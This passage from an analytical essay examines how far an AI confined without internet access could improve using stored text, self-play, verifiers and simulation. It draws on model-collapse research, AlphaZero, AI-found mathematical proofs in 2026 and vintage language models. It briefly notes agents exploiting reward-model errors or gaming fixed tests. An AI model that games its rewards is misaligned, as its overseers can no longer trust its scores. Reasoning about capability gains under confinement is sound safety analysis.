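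Finzi and colleagues also challenge the belief, from standard theory, that the order in which someone reads data makes no difference to the total information. They trained models on the same online chess games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Working out the board from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, but working out the moves from the board takes some understanding of chess. The models that saw the board first acquired more epiplexity. After further training, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side stood better and by how much.

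The other belief is that a model can't learn more from data than went into producing them. Finzi and colleagues answer with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

A confined AI could therefore become more capable by reordering its stored text, hiding parts of it and trying to predict them, or running simulations. The data processing inequality still applies. A model trained on rule 54 learns about rule 54, and playing chess for a year wouldn't help the AI work out the election result. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

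### Feedback, coverage and resources

Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and aligned, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. He imagines an observer outside the system who judges the agent's performance. Because the system is closed, the observer can't send those judgments to the agent, which has to learn from a substitute score that the system computes for itself.

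Without feedback, the agent would change in no particular direction. The feedback also has to match what the observer wants, and keep matching as the agent gets better at finding loopholes. This is easy in chess, because the rules determine who has won. If the designers rewarded capturing pieces instead, the agent might become very good at capturing pieces while losing games. Nothing inside the system would correct this, because reinforcement learning, as Schaul points out, uses feedback to correct behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself.

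A closed system also needs to cover a wide range of situations, and its own choices determine which ones it learns from. A chess program that always plays the same opening against itself may never encounter the positions that another opponent would steer towards. Even perfect feedback wouldn't help, because the program gets feedback only on the moves it tries.

Schaul treats resources as a practical problem that may go away as computing power grows, because fairly simple methods have solved hard problems when given enough of it. That seems too hasty for a claim about *any* capability, because minimax already meets the other two conditions for chess but would take 10²⁴ years to run.

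Schaul's worked example is a closed system for mathematics. It contains an agent that writes statements and proofs, a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent earns a point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also add its own lemmas to the list. Over time it could learn to break theorems into parts and formulate reusable lemmas, and Schaul imagines it eventually proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed). Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty about feedback.

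In open-ended language, feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet. No checker can determine whether an essay is wise or a business plan is sound. Schaul went through the usual ways of training language models in 2024 and found none of them sufficient for a closed system:

- **Predicting the next word** gives a reliable score, but the score matches what people want from the model only loosely, and it can't take the model beyond its training text.
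- **Human ratings** reflect what people want by definition, but collecting them opens the system.
- **A reward model**, a second model trained to imitate human ratings, can run inside the box. But the agent can learn to exploit its errors, and it becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it was trained on.

Coverage is also difficult, because a model that learns from its own text may drift or become less varied. Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with fixed rules and a score at the end. A reliable score is much easier to design for one narrow game than for language in general. Something would still have to decide which games are worth playing, and Schaul leaves open how a closed system could do this well.

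The word "any" is also too broad, because aligned feedback about contingent facts requires information that confinement removes. To reward an agent for naming the winner of yesterday's election, for example, the system must already contain the result. Schaul asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers who begin with Socrates and deliberate undisturbed for millennia, without going out to observe anything. They might produce a great deal of mathematics, but they could not learn what lies across the Atlantic.

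### Models that copy themselves

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion: a model that trains mostly on its own output will degenerate. Zenil, who works at King's College London, describes training as a series of rounds. P is the true distribution of real data, Q₀ is the first model's distribution, and α is the share of fresh real data in each round. The remaining data come from the latest model. If every new model reproduces its training mixture perfectly, then after t rounds

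Qₜ = (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) P + (1 − α)ᵗ Q₀.

With 10% real data per round, the first model's weight falls to 12% after 20 rounds and to about 0.5% after 50, so the series converges on the truth. With no real data, Qₜ always equals Q₀, so a model that imitates itself can at best stay as it is.

Real models do worse, because they learn from finite samples. An output that appears once in N outputs, on average, has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of N. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce that output again. Small errors also accumulate, since there are no real data to correct them.

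Researchers call this decline model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, and cites a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues as part of the work that drew attention to the danger. According to Zenil, diversity disappeared quickly in the early experiments on collapse, starting with the rarest kinds of data.

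Later work made the danger look much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that models deteriorate if each round's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but that collapse does not occur if the synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data.

A simple calculation shows why keeping the old data makes such a difference. Suppose each round adds a random error with variance σ² to the average of the data. If new data replace old, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance is 100σ². If each round instead adds an equal-sized batch to the existing data, the error in the k-th batch shifts the overall average by only 1/k of that error. The total variance is then σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64σ².

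That is still more than the σ² of the real data alone. Similarly, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping the original data prevents collapse but doesn't by itself improve a model.

Zenil concludes that artificial general intelligence can't be developed in a closed box, but the argument doesn't establish this for an AI with a stored copy of the web. Such an AI can return to real data in every round, and its operators can add new files. The stored data would keep correcting the AI's errors, except about things that changed after the copy was made.

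The data processing inequality limits only what the model can know about P. It does not rule out growth in intelligence within a closed loop, though Zenil also uses it to argue that such growth is impossible. A model can become far better at chess without any new information about P, provided that it does something other than imitate itself.

### Self-play with and without documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at Meta, measured how much a fixed set of documents adds to self-play. A single language model played two roles. As the Challenger, it read a passage and wrote a question whose answer was in the passage. As the Reasoner, it tried to answer without seeing the passage. The Reasoner earned a reward for each correct answer, and the Challenger earned most when the Reasoner was right in about half of its eight attempts, so the questions got harder as the Reasoner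 improved. Given a passage about the solar system, the Challenger at first asked for the Moon's diameter. Later in training, it used the same passage to ask how far an alien planet must be from its star for the planet's moon to produce perfect eclipses.

Liu and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-play without documents. A model that generates both the questions and the answers trains on its own mistakes, and the Challenger has no information that the Reasoner lacks. They cite R-Zero, an earlier method of this kind, in which the accuracy of the model's answers to its own questions fell from 79% to 63% within a few rounds.

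The most direct comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that averaged 35.8% on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests before self-play training. Self-play without documents raised the average to 40.7%, and self-play with documents raised it to 43.9%. Training without documents therefore produced about 60% of the improvement that training with documents did.

Liu and colleagues also compared their full method with R-Zero and Absolute Zero on four models. Absolute Zero generates its own programming tasks and checks the answers by running the code.

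| Starting model | Before | R-Zero (no documents) | Absolute Zero (code) | SPICE (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat R-Zero by about five points on the smaller model in each family and by about two and a half on the larger one. Perhaps the larger models had already learned more of what the documents contain, but four models are too few to tell.

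The choice of documents also affected the scores. With only mathematical documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4% on the mathematics tests and 29.8% on the general ones. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%.

SPICE used a fixed set of 20,000 documents, and its training method needs no live connection. Liu and colleagues call the documents an external source and present the results as evidence against closed-loop learning, but for the purposes of confinement, SPICE is also a closed system. It starts with more information than the version without documents, which itself had already learned from outside data because it started from a pretrained model.

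### A verifier inside the box

Schaul and Zenil differ on other points, but they agree that a closed system can improve itself if it contains a reliable verifier. Schaul's mathematical example depends on a proof checker. Zenil exempts systems whose "ground truth" is part of a formal environment that a computer can run, and accepts AlphaZero as a case of self-improvement without outside data.

A verifier helps because it lets the model train on only its correct outputs instead of all of them. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 10% of its attempts. If it trains on every attempt and learns to imitate them perfectly, it will still succeed only 10% of the time. If it trains only on the proofs that pass the verifier, perfect imitation would let it succeed every time, and some of the skill may carry over to other theorems. The verifier only identifies which of the model's own proofs are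 correct, and supplies no information about the outside world.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts would need about a billion tries to find its first correct example, so coverage and resources still limit what it can learn.

Schaul and Zenil also distrust the same substitutes. Schaul expects an agent to exploit a reward model's errors in the long run. Zenil argues that a learned judge will decay along with the model it judges, and that a model will game a simple fixed test. But they disagree about what to do without a formal verifier. Schaul would assemble many narrow games with dependable scores, while Zenil wants systems that infer explicit programs and causal mechanisms from their data. SPICE is an intermediate case. It rewards answers that match one taken from a document, so the reward is only as reliable as the document and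 the Challenger's reading of it.

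## Games, code and mathematics: where practice without outside data has worked

Go offers the clearest test of whether a system with a verifier also needs human examples, because DeepMind trained Go programs both with and without them.

### Go from the rules alone

The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the imitation step. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner, and it used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. It had no human games and none of the hand-written descriptions of positions that earlier versions used.

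AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At first these are meaningless, because the network's internal numbers are random. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and ends up with a better-informed set of probabilities, π. It chooses its move from π. At the end of the game, the rules supply the true result z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

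(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has a small extra term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) The first part shrinks as the forecast approaches the actual result, and the second as the network's first impression approaches the conclusion it reached after searching. A better first impression makes the next search better, and so on.

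After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. In a longer run of 40 days, with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games. (It also used hand-written features, so the human games may not explain the whole difference.)

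Human games saved time at the beginning. The ladder, a simple chase that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things a Go beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in its training. Still, human games don't seem to have raised the programs' final level.

In December 2017, DeepMind described AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program built on decades of human knowledge. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. Those four hours used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, so replacing human knowledge with practice took a lot of computing power.

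Self-play can also leave serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged a large ring of stones, and human players learned to do the same. KataGo had rarely or never had to defend against this tactic, which is the coverage problem Schaul describes. But Wang and colleagues found the weakness by computation, using a copy of KataGo to practise on, so a confined AI could in principle look for its own weaknesses in the same way.

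### Programming exercises that check themselves

Go has one fixed set of rules, but a system that practices programming can invent a new exercise every time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the code-based method in the comparison with SPICE, to do this. A language model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of these three pieces creates an exercise. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the input is [3, 1, 3] and the output is [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it ([1, 3, 1] would also work), or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

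The same model sets the exercises and solves them. It gets a reward for each correct answer. It also gets a reward for each exercise it sets, equal to 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if they all fail. The model therefore gets 0.875 for setting an exercise that it solves once in eight attempts, and nothing for setting one that it always solves.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model for programming. After self-play, its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the self-play had included no mathematics problems. Its average across both subjects was slightly higher than that of similar models trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems collected by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2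 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the self-play stage. Qwen had already been trained on an enormous amount of code and mathematics, and the jump in mathematics probably came in large part from learning to use that earlier training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in models whose reinforcement learning used checkable answers. These models did better than the models they had started from when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training that raises the 1% to 90% greatly improves the first attempt but barely changes which problems the model can solve in hundreds of attempts.

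Practice without outside data seems to do more than make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If it did only that, the gains would level off once the model became reliable. The 2025 experiments that pointed to this limit used small models and short training runs. By late 2026, language models were proving theorems that no earlier model would have reached in a few hundred attempts.

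### Proofs with the connection off

In mathematics, the verifier is usually Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean runs offline, but the model may still have had web access, so that has to be checked for each result.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Scientific American reported that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The human contestants faced the same restriction, and olympiad problems are meant to be solvable from memory and reasoning.

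Research problems are a harder test, because a solution may depend on an obscure paper. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems that an internal version of its model Astra had found. They included new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI did not say whether Astra had web access.

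Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the company's publicly available model Claude Fable then reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt, no internet and no human help. His claim comes secondhand through the AI critic Gary Marcus and Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. If true, this is the most direct evidence so far that a confined AI can do original mathematics at the research frontier.

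However, the test doesn't measure how much internet access helps, because Astra and Fable are different models and the missing half may have nothing to do with the internet. Measuring that would require running one model on the same problems with and without a connection. Whoever chose the problems also knew that an AI could solve each one, which is useful outside information. The test cut Fable off only while it was working, and Fable's earlier training may have involved the live web.

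### Proofs with the connection on, or with no word about it

In the same month, Anthropic described a case in which the model had web access. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function (points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked together for a day and a half, running thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

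Claude reached the result by combining recent papers on the spacing of the zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Anthropic mentions downloads only at the checking stage, when Claude fetched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already made the same discovery. A theorem's truth follows from the axioms, so a confined AI could have found and checked the same proof, but it would not have known whether the proof was new, because someone might have published it recently.

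OpenAI followed in October with a far larger release, 722 papers in 372 groups. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something worth publishing. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing used per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but does not mention web access.

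At these rates, knowing in advance which problems are within reach gives an AI log₂(4,000/372), or about 3.4, bits of information per problem. This is roughly the advantage Fable had in August. An AI could make up for not having this information by trying about eleven times as many problems.

Later in October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Since 1999, theorists had assumed that even the best method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Claude found a method whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪*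 that Anthropic's paper credits the core algorithm to Claude with no human intervention. The paper's abstract does not mention web access.

The 3-SAT result shows that a model that learns from human writing need not repeat its mistakes. Hundreds of papers had relied on the assumption that no such algorithm exists, so a model that only repeated the literature would have given the wrong answer. With a precise definition of the problem and a way to check proofs, the model could correct the experts without new information from outside.

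### The Riemann hypothesis

Schaul had imagined a closed system that builds up lemmas with Lean until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

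The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, then N × m can't exceed d, so a larger m gives a tighter limit on N. The whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times at one point. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repeated vanishing with a long chain of "theta lifts". Theta lifts convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

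Unlike Schaul's closed system, Alpöge's project had help from outside. Torres (2026), citing Quanta Magazine, reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided the project for months. By his own account, he steered the work towards the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Outside news may also have helped. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6, less than six weeks before he and Claude finished. An AI whose stored copy predated the announcement would not have known about that result.

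The operators of a confined AI could have given it both kinds of help. It is unclear whether Claude itself had web access. Neither the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge's note nor the Associated Press report by Golden (2026), *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, covers this.

Checking the proof did not require a network connection. Maier reports that volunteers rebuilt the whole archive on a machine isolated from the network and got exactly the same result. The archive must also include a proof of every theorem it uses that Mathlib doesn't already contain. This is useful for an AI that works from memory, because if it misremembers a published theorem, Lean will reject the faulty proof.

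But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result on fluid flow does not match the written proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked the formal statement in Mathlib. That statement is the main thing a confined AI would have needed people to get right, and it is very short compared with the proof.

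### A rich start and an empty one

All these language models had read much of human mathematics before they began. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites via Quanta. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The 2026 proofs therefore show how far an AI can get by thinking when it already knows much of mathematics.

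Experts had greatly underestimated how far this could go. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had predicted that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035. Schaul had also suggested that language models, though broadly competent at the start, might be less efficient than AlphaZero at learning beyond that point. In mathematics, at least, they have still gone well beyond what people knew.

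Learning mathematics from scratch has been much less successful. Poesia and colleagues (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024) gave a small, untrained model only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. The model invented conjectures and tried to prove them, and it gradually managed harder ones, but it remained at the level of elementary exercises. It was tiny by current standards, so a larger model might go much further. Mathematics is also less suited to self-play than Go, where every game ends with a winner and the opponent is always about equally strong. Most statements a beginner could write down are trivial, false or far too hard, and a model given only the axioms lacks the centuries of human choices about which ones are worth proving.

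In comments summarised by Harvey, Gary Marcus said in August that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, unlike cancer research and military strategy. That seems right, and it makes success in mathematics weak evidence about how a confined AI would do in those fields. But software mostly shares these advantages with mathematics, and so does any engineering problem for which the confined AI has an accurate simulator.

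## Models trained on less of the world's text

To test what an AI can work out without the kind of reading that those proofs drew on, an experimenter would have to remove some piece of knowledge from all of the AI's training text, then see whether the AI arrives at it anyway. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a certain date, come closest to this experiment. A model trained only on text from before 1931 should have no information about the transistor, so the experimenter can check its guesses against what is now known.

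To make a model reliably ignorant of something, developers have to keep it out of the training text, because telling a present-day model to forget it isn't enough. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study the human mind, a modern model pretending to have an earlier knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably leave out what it knows about later events.

### A library that ends in 1930

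Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. (They chose the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.)

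They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing in training, but trained it on web pages. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the text.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. It did about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic but fell behind mainly on knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions were unfair because they asked about things that did not exist in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

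About half of talkie's deficit came from questions it couldn't fairly be expected to answer, and an AI with an old stored copy of the web would have the same trouble with recent events. Levine and colleagues suspect the other half came from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects, neither of which has much to do with confinement.

### Python for a reader from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie can learn something entirely new from a few examples, using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python. They put some randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at every exercise, and counted how many exercises it solved at least once.

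The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, whose training data included plenty of code. The vintage models improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct answer they gave was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the original function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

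Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copied the example and changed a symbol at random would also sometimes get the same answer in 100 attempts.

After much more training, talkie came close to its modern twin. *talkie-1930-coder* is talkie with further training on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software. On 446 real repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified test, it solved 4.48% on average, or 20 tasks. The twin also had further training on records from the same collection, and it scored 5.75%, or about 26 tasks, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page. talkie's five runs ranged from 16 tasks to 23, so a difference of six is about as large as the variation between runs.

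Both scores are very low by the standards of 2026, and an easier test might separate the two models more clearly. Even so, once the model that had read almost nothing about computers received the right files, it scored close to the one that had read the web. The operators of a confined AI could also give it the right files, but they would have to know which ones it needed, and someone outside would have to have produced them.

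### How quickly the future becomes strange

Researchers can also use a vintage model to measure how fast a confined AI's knowledge goes out of date. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the surprise of each one. If the model assigns a description the probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, which they divided by the length of the text in bytes. In English, a byte is usually one character. For a description of 100 characters, a rise of 0.1 bits per byte adds 10 bits, which makes the text about a thousand times less likely under the model.

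talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The gradual rise makes sense. News from 1932 mostly concerns people, countries and machines that a reader in 1930 already knew about, while news from 1965 may concern astronauts. By then the model lacks so much of the background that another 20 years make little difference.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, and other vintage models did worse on events after their cutoffs. The performance of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat over the whole period. The vintage models therefore do worse because of the missing text, not because later descriptions are harder for any model to predict.

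This doesn't show that talkie can forecast the early 1930s. Surprise depends on vocabulary and style as well as on events, and it can be low for an election result because the model assigned a substantial probability to both outcomes.

### Bad scans, leaked text and small models

Publishers in 1930 left no digital files, so all of talkie's text came from scans of paper. Conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that in Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software, built on modern AI models, makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages. Bad scans weaken talkie in addition to the 1930 cutoff, so comparing it with the twin probably overstates the effect of the missing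 decades.

Later knowledge can leak past the filters through a book with the wrong date in its catalogue record, or a modern introduction to an old novel. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the president in 1936 and list his legislation. The current version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It can sometimes even answer questions about the 1950s, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on an article in *Nature*.

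More knowledge can leak in when developers train a vintage model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to chat with it, and the smaller talkie was writing modern-style lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, letting a training answer contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

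A little leakage hardly affects an average score, but it could invalidate an experiment on discovery. If a vintage model came up with the transistor, researchers would have to show that its training data had never mentioned one, even in a footnote.

The most serious problem is size. Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of school science questions, most with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

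| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The vintage models in the table are all weak. talkie is slightly ahead of a small OpenAI model from 2019 and far behind Qwen3-4B, which has fewer parameters but was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 140 times as many as talkie. The table can't isolate the effect of an extra decade of text, because the vintage models differ in size and amount of training text as well as in cutoff.

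talkie even has trouble with its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, gives the conversational version of talkie 22.6% for historical knowledge, against 98.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini has read modern history books too, so the comparison is not a clean one. (With a different scoring method, based on the probability that a model gives to authentic period answers, talkie's base version came first in every category.) But a model that has forgotten or never absorbed much of its own library is a poor guide to what a strong reasoner could derive from the same library.

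In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger talkie, comparable to GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. It does not seem to have been released by then. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for general intelligence at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test would be to train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

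This is much fairer than asking for the theory from a few frames of a falling apple. A library from 1911 contains special relativity, the mathematics of curved space, and Einstein's early thoughts on gravity. It also contains a way to check the answer, the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory can't explain, which is about 43 arcseconds per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) General relativity predicts an extra turn per orbit of

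6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. A confined AI could do this calculation with numbers from a 1911 reference book, without any new observations. Whether it could find the theory would depend mostly on its reasoning, since it would already have the evidence.

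The best-known attempt is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. According to 张, Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. This is harder than Hassabis's version, because special relativity dates from 1905. But Hla gave the model strong hints. He described physical effects such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

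The model occasionally gave a good answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once said that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to the concept of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics books without showing an understanding of how the effects were related. Even the good answer depended partly on twentieth-century knowledge, because Hla knew which effect to ask about.

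These failures do little to answer Hassabis's question. GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, scored 36.7% on the easier school science questions and did no better than guessing on the harder ones. A model that weak at school science would be unlikely to discover relativity, whatever text it had access to.

Some researchers think that a larger model would fail too. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued in January 2026 that language models can't "jump" as Einstein did. A jump is an abduction, the invention of a new explanation for a puzzling observation, whereas ordinary learning extracts a pattern from a lot of data. If such jumps needed bodily experience, such as the feeling of falling, a confined AI would be at a permanent disadvantage.

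*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that experience of this kind may help but isn't always necessary. Its example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts after finding a contradiction in the theory, without any physical interaction. The example is good evidence that a body isn't always needed, but it is weaker evidence that a confined AI could do the same, because Planck was working from very recent measurements of heat radiation. A colleague had told him about the latest ones only weeks before. With only a stored copy of the previous year's literature, he might have seen no contradiction.

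Another experiment that 张 describes is more worrying because its data were sufficient. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but did not find the law. It behaved as if each system had a different law of gravity, and all of these were wrong. A confined AI could likewise have the right information and still learn only separate rules for separate cases.

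However, that model was specialised, and the language models of late 2026 have made what look very much like jumps in mathematics. In May 2026, an AI result refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan himself called it a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. General relativity also combined existing ideas to a considerable extent, so it is hard to say in advance that a frontier model with a 1911 library would fail.

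*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that an AI could rediscover old theories that researchers withheld from it, but fail to find comparable new ones. The obstacle might then be physics itself, if the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. In that case, a confined AI would need results from new experiments, which it couldn't get by thinking more.

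A proper Hassabis test needs a model as capable as today's best ones, and there may not be enough old text to train it in the usual way. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, but even small modern models are trained on tens of trillions. So the test depends on how far computing power can make up for the missing text.

### The price of half the data

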